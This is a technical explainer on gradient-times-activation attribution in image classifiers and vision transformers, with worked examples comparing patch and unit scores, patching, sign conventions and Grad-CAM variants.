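# Gradient-Times-Activation Attribution in Vision Models: Scoring Image Patches and Internal Units, and Testing the Rankings

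## What is being scored, and what a correct score would mean

An attribution score is meant to measure how much one part of an image, or one internal part of a vision model, contributed to a chosen output of the model on that image. If a classifier labels a photograph "dog", the scores indicate which regions of the photograph, or which components inside the model, led to that label. One of the simplest and most widely used methods multiplies a part's activation (its value on that image) by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, which estimates the effect of removing the part. People then rank the parts by score and look at the top of the list, so it matters a lot whether the order is correct.

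Separate research communities developed the work on scoring image regions and the work on scoring internal components. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the first feature attribution and the second component attribution. They argue that the two share techniques and differ mainly in what they score. This is true of gradient-times-activation, which uses the same computation to score both.

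### From pixels to a logit

VGG-16 is an older convolutional image classifier that people still use to test attribution methods. Its first layer slides a set of small filters across a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Each filter produces a map, called a channel, with one number per position that is large where the local pattern matches the filter. Later layers apply the same operation to the maps below them, and pooling steps shrink the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small block. The last convolutional layer has 512 channels of 14 by 14 values, so each value, or activation, still has a rough location in the photograph. The final layers combine all these values into one logit per class, which is the model's raw score for that class before conversion into a probability. Attribution scores most often explain this logit.

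*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard vision transformer, which instead starts by cutting the image into square patches. An image of H by W pixels with patches of P by P pixels gives N = HW/P² patches, so the photograph above gives 196 when P is 16. A linear map turns each patch's pixel values into a vector, called the patch's token, and the model adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The model also puts a class token, which belongs to no patch, at the front of the sequence.

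These 197 tokens pass through a stack of layers. ViT-Base, the smallest of the three sizes that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe, has 12 layers, and each of its tokens is a vector of 768 numbers. Each layer has two steps. In the attention step, every token receives a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, and 12 attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. Then a small network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token separately using 3,072 neurons. The model adds the result of each step to the token instead of overwriting it. This running sum is called the residual stream. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the central state that all components read from and write to. After the last layer, a linear map turns the class token into logits.

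A token starts out as a description of one patch, but the first attention step already mixes in content from other tokens. By the middle layers, a token's score is no longer straightforwardly a score for the patch at its position. Scoring also depends on the model's design. Swin, another vision transformer, has no class token, so Karayalçin and colleagues used the average over its tokens. Adding up contributions works better in some models than in others. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) compares two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. In the transformer version, individual components make additive contributions to the residual stream. In the convolutional version, a function that sets negative values to zero follows every residual connection, so the early layers' contributions no longer simply sum to the output.

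A "unit" is any internal part of the model that can receive a score, such as one of ViT-Base's 144 attention heads or 36,864 MLP neurons. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because networks represent more features than they have neurons (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025, *Prisma*). A common remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of many rarely active directions, called latents. The sparse autoencoders that Joseph and colleagues released expand 768 numbers from a single layer into 49,152 latents.

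### A gradient in numbers

Suppose a unit has an activation of 2.0 and the "dog" logit is 5.0. If we raise the activation to 2.1 and recompute the later layers, the logit rises to 5.3. The logit rose by 0.3 when the activation rose by 0.1, so the gradient of the logit with respect to this activation is about 3. A negative gradient would mean that the logit falls as the activation rises.

The gradient describes how the logit changes only near an activation of 2.0, and it would be the same there whether the slope held all the way down to zero or the curve went flat below 1.5. If the slope held, setting the activation to zero would take the logit from 5.0 to −1.0. If the curve went flat, the logit would stop falling at 3.5.

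### Where, which and what

Three questions are easily confused: where in the image the evidence for a class lies, which internal units carry it, and what those units represent. An example in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows that answering the first can leave the third unanswered. A classifier labelled a photograph of a bird "Northern Flicker", and a map of pixel scores highlighted the head, particularly the black eye and a red stripe. The map did not show whether the colour or the shape of these parts mattered, or how important they were relative to the feathers. Maps for other birds also highlighted the head or upper body, almost regardless of species. When Achtibat and colleagues split the evidence by channel and looked at example images for each channel, they found that the dotted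 texture of the plumage was the most relevant feature.

A table with image regions along one side and channels along the other can answer the first two questions together. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) contains such a table for photographs of animals, computed with a more elaborate backward rule than the plain gradient. Half of the evidence passes through 24 of the 512 channels in a late layer, compared with 65 channels in an earlier one. The ten leading channels for the animal's head draw 76% of their evidence from the head, which is more than the head's share of the overall evidence on all 200 photographs. Because a channel can also carry evidence from the body, a list of important channels cannot replace a map of the image regions.

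Determining what a channel represents requires evidence beyond its score. Researchers commonly collect the images on which a channel is most active, but Achtibat and colleagues found that strongly active channels are not always useful to the model, and they instead collected the images on which the channel was most relevant to the prediction. A score can establish that channel 274 in a late layer of VGG-16 matters for the label "dog", but the claim that the channel stands for fur is a person's interpretation of a dozen image crops.

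### Interventions as the yardstick

Whether a score is correct depends on what one holds it against, and the usual choice is an intervention: change the part, let all later layers recompute, and record how far the output moves. In the notation of *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), a part has activation a, the intervention shifts it by δ, and the true effect on an output M is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

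Interventions differ in the value they put in. Ablation replaces the activation with a baseline that stands for the part's absence. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish zero ablation from mean ablation, which inserts the average over a dataset, and they consider the mean slightly more principled because an activation of zero has no special meaning. For the unit in the numerical example, zero ablation sets δ to −2, and Δ is −6 if the slope holds and −1.5 if the curve goes flat. (Many methods flip the sign, so that a part that supports the class gets a positive score.)

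Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the value it took on a second, matched input. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Ablating a component removes everything it carries, including the fact that the sentence is in English and concerns a location. Inserting the component's value from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, so any effect on the answer points to the components that deal with the landmark. The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one activation overwritten by the saved value, records the change in the output, and repeats the second run for each component.

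Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied this to a vision transformer they had trained to count black shapes on the patch grid. They paired an image of two shapes with an image of only one of them. In the early layers, copying the extra shape's tokens into the one-shape run changed the answer from 1 to 2, as expected. In the middle layers, copying the tokens of the shape that appeared in *both* images from the two-shape run also changed the answer to 2, although the underlying pixels were identical. Those tokens had evidently picked up information about the rest of the image. Copying the class token changed the answer only in the final layers, even though a simple classifier trained on that token could read the count with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers. A part of the model can therefore contain information before the output depends on it there,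 and an intervention measures that dependence. Huang and Chang confirmed the patching pattern on 20 image pairs, but all the images were artificial and they studied only one model.

Even when measured exactly, a score is correct only for one image, one output, one replacement value and one direction of replacement, so a patch has no single correct score. Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show why the direction matters. When an output needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one in a corrupted run has no effect. When either A or B is enough, corrupting only one has no effect, so both score zero. A classifier that needs to find only one of a dog's two ears could likewise give each ear a score of zero when that ear alone is corrupted.

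### One pass per part, or one pass for all

Interventions can take a lot of compute because each one requires its own run of the model. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) gives the requirement as on the order of n times k forward passes for k parts and n inputs, compared with the order of n for a gradient estimate. Testing 196 patches or 144 heads on one image is manageable, but testing the 36,864 neurons of ViT-Base on a thousand images takes nearly 37 million passes.

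Some researchers patch every unit despite the computation required. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of a model that takes both images and text, patches all 1,152 attention heads one at a time. It scores each head by how much the patch changes the gap between two logits, one for the answer the patch should produce and one for the model's own answer, averaged over many cases. This is probably close to the largest number of units that can be patched exhaustively without difficulty. The method soon becomes impractical for individual neurons or autoencoder latents, and *AtP* (2024) notes that the largest language models may have billions of parts to score.

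Gradients can score every part without a separate forward pass for each one. A forward pass with one part altered shows how that change affects every output. A backward pass starts from one output and applies the chain rule layer by layer, using the derivatives for one layer's activations and the saved activations to compute the derivatives for the layer before. By the time it reaches the pixels, it has computed a derivative for every activation in between. When the replacement values come from a second input, the model must process that input as well. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) therefore counts two forward passes and one backward pass for attribution patching, the gradient-based approximation of activation patching, however many parts are scored.

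The estimates save computation but are less accurate than exact measurements. Working with language models, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) observe in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that the estimates can be far from the measured effects, and that checking every estimate would undo the saving in computation.

### Rankings and what people do with them

A score can be wrong in size and still be useful, because it can still rank the parts correctly. If every estimate were exactly double the measured effect, for example, the ranking would be perfect. Some methods rank by absolute value, which places a part that strongly opposes the class as high as one that strongly supports it. Others rank by signed value, which puts the opposing part last.

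To compare two attribution maps, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, use two measures that have since become common. Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked parts that two lists have in common. Spearman's rank correlation takes in the whole list. If d is the difference between a part's positions in the two lists and n is the number of parts, then, in the absence of ties,

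ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Suppose one method ranks four patches 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4. Two patches differ by one place each, so the sum of squared rank differences, Σd², is 2 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give a value near 0.

On long lists, rank correlation and top-ten overlap can give very different results, so a high correlation over hundreds of parts is weak evidence that two rankings agree on the few parts anyone will look at. If two rankings of 196 patches are identical except that the top ten have swapped places, as a block, with the next ten, the top-ten overlap is zero. The rank correlation is still 0.998, because only twenty patches have moved, by ten places each. If two rankings instead share the same top ten in the same order but arrange the other 186 patches at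 random, the overlap is perfect and the correlation averages about 0.15.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. The set of top features was the most critical part of an explanation for 21 of them, who typically look at the first five to ten. The order within that set mattered to 18 and the sign of each contribution to 19, while 24 thought that raw values from different methods were not directly comparable. The quoted examples concern loans, not images, but a raw score for an image patch is no easier to interpret than one for a salary.

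The ranking determines which image regions a person is shown and which of the model's internal units they examine. Ghorbani and colleagues imagine a clinician who, after a model classifies a pathology image as malignant, directs further investigation, perhaps even a biopsy, to the highest-scoring region. Achtibat and colleagues sort a layer's units by relevance and examine the first few, since inspecting example images for every unit is tedious with 512 channels and infeasible with 49,152 latents.

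Pruning makes a model smaller by removing units, starting with the lowest-ranked. In *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020), researchers scored the attention heads of BERT, a language model, and removed the lowest-scoring heads first. This worked much better than ranking the heads by how much accuracy the model lost without each one. *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) brings head pruning to vision models. An engineer who prunes needs the lowest-ranked units to be dispensable and can tolerate some disorder at the top of the ranking. A clinician looking at three highlighted regions of an image needs the top to be accurate and can tolerate some disorder at the bottom.

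## Activation times gradient, added up by patch or by unit

A gradient estimate avoids a separate run for each part by treating the model as a straight line near its current state. Let f(a) be the chosen output, such as the "dog" logit, as a function of one part's activation a, while the other activations in that layer keep their values. Let g be the gradient of the output at a, and let b be the baseline. The first-order Taylor expansion predicts the output at the baseline from the value and the slope at a:

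f(b) ≈ f(a) + (b − a) · g.

Rearranging gives the part's estimated contribution,

f(a) − f(b) ≈ (a − b) · g,

and with a baseline of zero this is simply a · g, activation times gradient. The unit in the earlier example scores 2 × 3 = 6, which is correct if the slope holds all the way down to zero and four times too large if the curve is flat below 1.5.

The exact effect of setting one input to zero is that input multiplied by its average gradient between zero and its actual value (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*). In the flat case, the gradient is 0 for the first three quarters of the way and 3 for the last quarter, so the average is 0.75 and the exact effect is 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. The score's error comes entirely from using the gradient at the input's actual value instead of this average.

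Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, carry the expansion further, with all the parts moving to their baselines at once. Each first-order term belongs to a single part, so it doesn't need to be divided. Some second-order terms also belong to a single part, but others involve pairs of parts, and a method has to divide those between the two. Activation times gradient drops all the second-order terms. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, drop them mainly because they take a lot of computation. They add that the ReLU, a common activation function that keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, encourages a smaller second-order term. This second reason is weaker than it sounds, because a ReLU network is only piecewise linear, and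 a step all the way to zero often crosses from one linear piece into another.

### When the scores add up to the output

The estimate is exact for a linear model. If f is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, each part's gradient equals its weight at every input. The score (a − b) · g then equals the effect of ablating the part, and the scores of several parts add up to the effect of ablating them together. The scores of all parts add up to the difference between the output and its value at the baseline. This property is called completeness, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) lists it among the axioms that its method, integrated gradients, satisfies.

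The different methods also largely agree on linear models. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, for a sufficiently smooth model, any method that satisfies completeness, linearity and a sensitivity condition equals gradient times input plus a remainder, which is zero when the model is linear. Known faults of gradient times input, such as a tendency to behave like an edge detector, may therefore carry over to the more elaborate methods.

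Image classifiers are not linear, but one class of them keeps the completeness. Take a network made of convolutions, ReLUs and pooling steps, and remove the biases, which are the constants that each layer adds regardless of its input. Doubling the input now doubles the output of every layer and therefore the logit. More generally, F(αx) = αF(x) for any α ≥ 0. Differentiating both sides with respect to α and then setting α to 1 gives

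Σ xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ = F(x).

The left side is the sum of the input-times-gradient scores, and the right side is the logit. Since the output at an all-zero input is zero, the scores are complete for a zero baseline.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, reach the same result through integrated gradients. The gradient of such a network is constant along the straight line from zero to the image, so its average along the line equals its value at the image. One backward pass therefore replaces the roughly 20 to 300 gradient calculations normally needed. Hesse and colleagues built such networks by removing the biases from standard ones, and they report only a minor effect on accuracy in the two application areas they tried.

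A network with a single ReLU is enough to check this. Let the output be ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. The output is 5, the gradients are 2 and −1, and the scores are 6 and −1, which add up to the output. Adding a bias of −1 inside the ReLU lowers the output to 4. The output at zero input is still 0 and the gradients are unchanged, so the scores still total 5, which is 1 more than the output.

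Completeness constrains only the sum of the scores, so a single score can still differ from the effect of removing its input. Even in the version without a bias, setting x₁ to zero lowers the output from 5 to 0, a drop of 5, while x₁ scored 6. Scores can also match the effects of removal without adding up to the output. If the output is the product of two activations, 2 and 3, removing either one lowers the output by 6. Each activation also scores 6, so the scores total 12 for an output of 6. Hesse and colleagues show that halving the scores restores completeness for outputs like this one, which quadruple when the input doubles. Each activation then scores 3, although removing it still lowers the output by 6.

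The same argument works from any hidden layer upwards, because only the layers above it need to scale in this way. Ordinary networks such as VGG-16 have biases, so their totals only approximately match the logit, and vision transformers can be much further off. The standard vision transformer rescales the class token to a fixed spread before its last linear map, so doubling the token just before the rescaling leaves the logits practically unchanged. The derivative argument then implies that the scores of the token's 768 numbers at that point sum to almost exactly zero, whatever the logit is.

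### The plain gradient answers a different question

The earliest gradient maps for images showed the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel, without multiplying it by the input. Ancona and colleagues explain the difference with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10. If the person puts 10,000 into the first investment and 500 into the second, the first contributes 10,500 to the final capital and the second only 5,000, although the second has almost ten times the gradient. The gradient is useful for deciding where to invest a little more money, but explaining where the predicted capital comes from requires the product.

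Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution because it describes the effect of tiny changes around the actual input. They call the product a global attribution because it describes an effect relative to a baseline. Taking the absolute value also loses the distinction between evidence for a class and evidence against it.

People first multiplied the gradient by the input because it made the maps look better. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, report that this can improve the maps substantially, and they note that the product is the first-order Taylor estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. The Taylor argument is a better reason to multiply than the visual improvement, which is poor evidence for the method because a map multiplied by the pixel values contains some of the photograph's own edges. Ancona and colleagues say it remains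 unclear how much of the sharpness comes from those edges.

### Where the score comes from

Shrikumar and colleagues discussed the product mainly as a method to improve on. Their proposal, DeepLIFT, compares each activation with a reference value, because an inactive ReLU has a gradient of zero but can still carry information. They also showed that layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method with its own rules for passing scores backwards, reduces to gradient times input when all the activation functions are piecewise linear and the rules include the biases. The proof works through the hidden layers, where each unit's score is its activation multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation.

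Researchers who wanted faster networks had arrived at the same product separately. *PerforatedCNNs* (Figurnov, Ibraimova and colleagues, 2015) saved computation by skipping some positions in a convolutional layer and filling in the gaps from neighbouring positions. It chose which positions to skip by estimating how much the loss would change if an activation became zero. (Training minimises the loss, which falls as the model assigns more probability to the correct class.) Molchanov and colleagues used the same estimate to remove entire channels. They describe their work as independent of Figurnov's and observe that the metric applies to different groupings of the same activations.

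Molchanov and colleagues trace pruning by Taylor expansion to Optimal Brain Damage, a 1990 method that used the second-order term and treated the first-order term as zero. Their own method uses the absolute value of the first-order term.

Attribution patching came later, from work on language models. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* estimates the effect of copying an activation from the run on a clean prompt into the run on a matched, corrupted prompt. The estimate is (clean − corrupted) · g, where g is the gradient on the corrupted run. This is the Taylor formula with the activation from the second input in place of the baseline. Nanda presents the method as a way to generate hypotheses to check with more rigorous methods. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, by Syed, Rager and Conmy, extended it to the connections between components, and *AtP* later identified two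 classes of failure.

These papers score different outputs, which affects what a high score means. A unit can raise the "dog" logit only because it raises every logit equally. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that such a unit effectively contributes nothing to the final probabilities, which depend only on differences between logits. They therefore subtract the average over all classes from the final layer's weights. Nanda scores the difference between two logits, so anything that favours both answers equally cancels. Because a gradient is linear in the output, the score for "dog minus cat" is the "dog" score minus the "cat" score, so comparing classes requires no new derivation.

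### One layer, one table of scores

A backward pass produces a gradient for every activation in a layer, so each layer yields a table of scores with one row per patch and one column per unit. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 196 positions and 512 channels, which makes 100,352 scores for one image. In a vision transformer, the rows are tokens. ViT-Base has 197 tokens and 3,072 MLP neurons per layer, which makes 605,184 scores per layer. One row belongs to the class token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the image, so a map of patch scores leaves out that row's scores.

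A small example with three patches, two units and a baseline of zero shows how the sums work. The activations of units 1 and 2 are 3 and 1 in patch A, 1 and 4 in patch B, and 0 and 2 in patch C. The gradients of the "dog" logit with respect to these activations are 2 and −1 in A, 1 and 0.5 in B, and 5 and −3 in C.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Patch sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1 × (−1) = −1 | 5 |
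| Patch B | 1 × 1 = 1 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 3 |
| Patch C | 0 × 5 = 0 | 2 × (−3) = −6 | −6 |
| Unit sum | 7 | −5 | 2 |

Adding along a row gives the patch's score, and adding down a column gives the unit's score. By these scores, patch A raises the "dog" logit the most and patch C lowers it, while unit 1 raises it and unit 2 lowers it. Both sets of scores total 2 because they add up the same six numbers. That total estimates how much the logit would drop if the entire layer were set to zero. If everything above the layer were a ReLU network without biases, the logit would be exactly 2.

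The largest gradient in the example is the 5 for unit 1 in patch C, and it counts for nothing because the unit is silent there. A map of plain gradients would put this cell at the top. The gradient does mean that raising the unit's activation in patch C to 0.1 would raise the logit by about 0.5, which is useful to someone who wants to change the answer. It is no help in explaining the present answer, since setting the activation to zero would change nothing. The same mistake is possible in ranking units. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, cite an earlier measure that can give poor results because it ignores the scale of the activations. (They also show that conductance, an earlier score for hidden units that is complete where the simple product in general is not, is a form of integrated gradients computed on the hidden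 layer.)

Scores can be added only within one layer. Nanda explains that an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, but that the score of a head in layer 7 cannot be added to the score of a head in layer 8. The later head's activation depends partly on the earlier head, so the sum would count some of the effect twice. In a bias-free version of VGG-16, for example, the scores in each of the 13 convolutional layers add up to the full logit, so adding the scores from all 13 layers would give 13 times the logit.

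### Signs and absolute values

In the table, unit 2 ranks last by signed sum, but it can also rank first. The order depends on whether one takes absolute values, and whether one does so before or after adding.

| Convention | Order of patches | Order of units |
|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | A (5), B (3), C (−6) | 1 (7), 2 (−5) |
| Absolute value after summing | C (6), A (5), B (3) | 1 (7), 2 (5) |
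| Absolute value before summing | A (7), C (6), B (3) | 2 (9), 1 (7) |

Every row of this table uses the same model and image, but the rankings differ. Patch C ranks last by signed sum, first by the absolute value of its sum, and second by the sum of absolute values. Unit 1 leads 7 to 5 if we take absolute values after summing, but unit 2 leads 9 to 7 if we take them before.

The signed sum suits questions about what supports the label, such as which region a clinician should look at. The absolute value of the sum estimates how much the output would change, in either direction, if the whole unit were removed. The sum of the absolute values is an upper bound, not an estimate of the effect of any particular ablation. Whichever patches unit 2 is removed from, the linear estimate of the effect is at most 9 in size.

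Published methods use all of these. Molchanov and colleagues average a channel's scores over positions and then take the absolute value. Figurnov and colleagues take absolute values first and then add over channels to score a position. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, separate positive from negative scores. To compare positive and negative evidence within a channel, they split the scores before adding over positions, which would give +2 and −7 for unit 2. To find groups of channels that act together, they later add first and keep only positive totals, which would exclude unit 2.

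Molchanov and colleagues tested whether pruning should take into account the sign of a channel's effect on the loss. They took a VGG-16 trained to recognise 200 species of birds, removed each of its 4,224 channels in turn, and measured the exact change in the loss. They then pruned the network in order of signed change, from the largest decrease in loss to the largest increase, and separately in order of absolute change, from smallest to largest. Pruning by absolute change kept accuracy higher, even though pruning by signed change starts with the channels that seem to do harm. Their explanation is that removing a channel with a large effect in either direction disturbs the rest of the network, and these disturbances accumulate. The experiment used one network and one dataset, without retraining between removals, so it supports using absolute values for pruning but provides little evidence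 about how to explain a single image.

Signs can also be misread because conventions differ. Deng and colleagues define the difference as baseline minus input, so a part that scores 6 in the convention used here scores −6 in theirs. Scores computed on the loss are also reversed, because evidence for the correct class lowers the loss. Anyone comparing two signed rankings should first check how each defines the difference and whether its scores were computed on the loss.

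### What the sums leave out

A patch's score doesn't show how much each unit contributed. Patch A's score of 5 is 6 from unit 1 plus −1 from unit 2, but contributions of 2 and 3 would give the same total. Adding up by unit instead hides the differences between patches. Unit 2's score of −5 comes almost entirely from patch C, and in patch B its contribution to "dog" is positive.

The patch sums and unit sums together still do not determine how much each unit contributes in each patch. Suppose unit 1 had scored 5, 3 and −1 in the three patches, and unit 2 had scored 0, 0 and −5. Every patch sum and unit sum would be the same as before, but unit 2 would contribute only in patch C, and patch B's support would come from unit 1. Ranking the patches or units by their sums would give the same result in both cases, so distinguishing them requires the individual cells.

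*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) presents a layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, as a cube of activations, and scores slices of it by summing activation times gradient over each position or each channel. A position's score can show that a region mattered for "Labrador retriever" but not whether the reason was a floppy ear or something else there, while a channel's score can show that the floppy-ear detector mattered but not which ear. The article calls both kinds of sum "extremely lossy", but showing every neuron would mean displaying tens of thousands of numbers, too many to read.

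It compromises by grouping cells that behave alike, using matrix factorisation, a standard way to approximate a large table with a few patterns. The grouping can use activations to describe what the network detected, gradients to describe what would change its answer, or their product to describe what caused the answer it gave. The groups apply only to the image used to compute them.

The most serious loss from summing occurs when positive and negative scores cancel. If one unit in a patch scores 6 and another scores −6, the patch's total is zero, the same as for a patch of empty sky to which no unit responds. Both patches look blank on the map, although changing one of the two units in the first patch could move the logit considerably.

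Melander and colleagues measured how positive and negative evidence relate within the channels of ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier, on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They mostly used integrated gradients with ten steps, because they consider gradient times activation prone to noise. In the early layers, channels with a lot of positive evidence also tended to have a lot of negative evidence, and this link weakened with depth. The two therefore often partly cancel in an early channel's net score, so a modest error in either can change the score's rank or even its sign. They tentatively suggest that neighbouring edges and textures are strongly correlated, and that early channels contribute both positive and negative evidence to remove this redundancy.

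For the vision transformer ViT-B, Melander and colleagues treated tokens as positions and added up each hidden dimension's scores over all of them. Ablating the units they selected this way worked less well than in the convolutional networks, and they leave open how best to combine scores across tokens. Addition may summarize the scores less well here because tokens mix their content, which makes a hidden dimension's values across tokens less alike than the values of one convolutional channel.

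### Averages over many images

Pruning a unit removes it for every image, so it requires a score that covers many of them. The average signed score is nearly useless for this when computed on the training loss because, as Molchanov and colleagues note, it tends to zero as training proceeds. If a channel's filter and bias both grow by 1%, its output after the ReLU also grows by 1%, and the resulting change in the average loss is proportional to the channel's average score. If this change were clearly different from zero, training would already have adjusted the weights to reduce the loss. In a fully trained network, an essential channel and a useless one can therefore both have average scores of about zero.

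Molchanov and colleagues take the absolute value of a channel's score on each image before averaging over images, so the average does not vanish. If the scores follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ, the average absolute score is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ, so ranking channels by this average amounts to ranking them by how much their scores vary from image to image.

The argument does not apply to a class logit, because training does not push the logit to a point where small changes average out. A unit can have a clearly positive average score for "dog" over photographs of dogs. But if the average also includes other images, a unit that scores +5 on half of them and −5 on the other half averages zero, and ranks below a unit that scores 1 on every image. Taking the absolute value for each image before averaging reverses the order, because the first unit then averages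 5 and the second still averages 1.

Rarely active units rank low under either average. A sparse autoencoder latent that scores 10 on five images out of a thousand, and zero on the rest, averages 0.05. A unit that scores 0.1 on every image ranks above it, although the latent may be decisive on those five. Averaging only over the images where a latent is active would raise its rank, but the ranking would no longer reflect how often the latent matters.

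Averaging patch scores across images has a different problem, because patches in the same position show different things in different photographs. Figurnov and colleagues found that on single images, the high-scoring positions in an early layer of AlexNet, another convolutional classifier, usually contained the most salient features. Averaged over the training set, the scores were highest towards the centre, because ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the middle. The average also showed a grid pattern, caused by the overlapping blocks of the network's pooling step. The averaged map suited their purpose, which was to choose one fixed set of positions to skip for all images. It would be a poor explanation of why the model labelled a particular photograph "dog", because it mostly reflects where subjects usually appear in the training photographs.

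## Methods that score image patches

Most well-known methods for scoring patches are variations on the patch sums in the preceding section. They differ in which activations they multiply by the gradient, and in whether they change the gradient first.

### Pixels and tokens

Input times gradient scores patches at the network's input. It multiplies each pixel value by the gradient of the logit with respect to that value, then adds up the products within each patch. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels with three colour channels contributes 768 products. Each sum belongs to one patch only, because no layer has mixed the patches yet. But the gradient has to travel back through every layer, and Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Explainability Transfer?* that gradients in deep networks can be noisy. Adding up 768 products evens out some of the noise, but it also lets real positive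 and negative evidence inside the patch cancel.

In a vision transformer, this sum is closely related to a score for the patch's first token. The model turns the patch's pixels x into a token by computing Ex + p, where E is a matrix and p collects the constants, namely the learned position vector and a bias. If g is the gradient of the logit with respect to the token, the chain rule gives the pixels a gradient of Eᵀg, so the pixel products add up to

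x · Eᵀg = (Ex) · g = (token · g) − (p · g).

The pixel score and the token score therefore differ only by p · g, the part that comes from the constants. A patch whose pixel values are all zero has a pixel score of zero, but its token score is usually nonzero.

One can also compute the score deeper in the network, by multiplying each of a token's 768 numbers by its gradient at a middle layer and adding up the products. The gradient then passes through fewer layers, but the token already contains information from elsewhere in the image. If a model computes its output from the class token, the patch tokens that leave the last layer don't affect the output, so their gradients are exactly zero. The deepest useful place to compute the score is therefore just before the final attention step, where the class token still collects information from the patches.

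### One weight per channel

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, usually works on the last convolutional layer. It averages each channel's gradient over all positions and uses the average as the channel's weight. At each position it multiplies every channel's activation by that channel's weight, adds up the products, and sets negative totals to zero:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ ∂F/∂Aₖ(i)

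map(i) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i) )

Here F is the logit, Aₖ(i) is the activation of channel k at position i, and Z is the number of positions. For VGG-16, the map is a 14 by 14 grid, which software enlarges to the size of the photograph.

Averaging the gradients can change the ranking. In the preceding section's table of three patches and two units, unit 1 has gradients of 2, 1 and 5, which average 8/3. Unit 2 has gradients of −1, 0.5 and −3, which average −7/6. Using these averages as weights, instead of the individual gradients, gives the following scores.

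| | Element-wise product | Grad-CAM before the ReLU | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 5 | 6.83 | 6.83 |
| Patch B | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Patch C | −6 | −2.33 | 0 |

Patch B has a positive element-wise score for "dog" but a score of zero in the Grad-CAM map. Unit 2 is strongly active in patch B and has a positive gradient there, but its large negative gradient in patch C makes its average gradient negative. Patch C also raises patch A's Grad-CAM score, because unit 1's gradient of 5 in patch C increases that unit's weight in every patch, even though unit 1 is inactive in patch C. The ReLU then sets both B and C to zero, so the map doesn't show the difference between their element-wise scores of +3 and −6.

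For some networks, averaging the gradients does no harm. Nishankar and colleagues trace Grad-CAM to the assumption that the feature maps relate linearly to the logit through global average pooling, which replaces each channel with its mean over all positions. If a linear map then turns these means into logits, a channel has the same gradient at every position, so averaging doesn't change it. ResNet-50 has this design, but VGG-16 doesn't, because its fully connected layers have a separate weight for each position.

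HiResCAM, by Draelos and Carin, omits the averaging. It multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position and adds over channels, which gives exactly the patch sums of 5, 3 and −6. This is an improvement if the gradients differ between positions for a real reason, such as a floppy ear counting for "dog" near the head and against it elsewhere, because averaging would lose that information. If the differences are mostly noise, though, averaging the 196 gradients gives a steadier weight.

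Both methods still rely on a gradient, which can be close to zero for a channel that matters a great deal. Desai and Ramaswamy's Ablation-CAM (2020) replaces it with a measurement. The method sets one whole channel to zero, reruns the layers above it, and uses the relative drop in the logit as the channel's weight:

wₖ = (F − Fₖ) / F,

where Fₖ is the logit without channel k. As in Grad-CAM, each weight then multiplies the channel's activations, and a ReLU removes negative totals.

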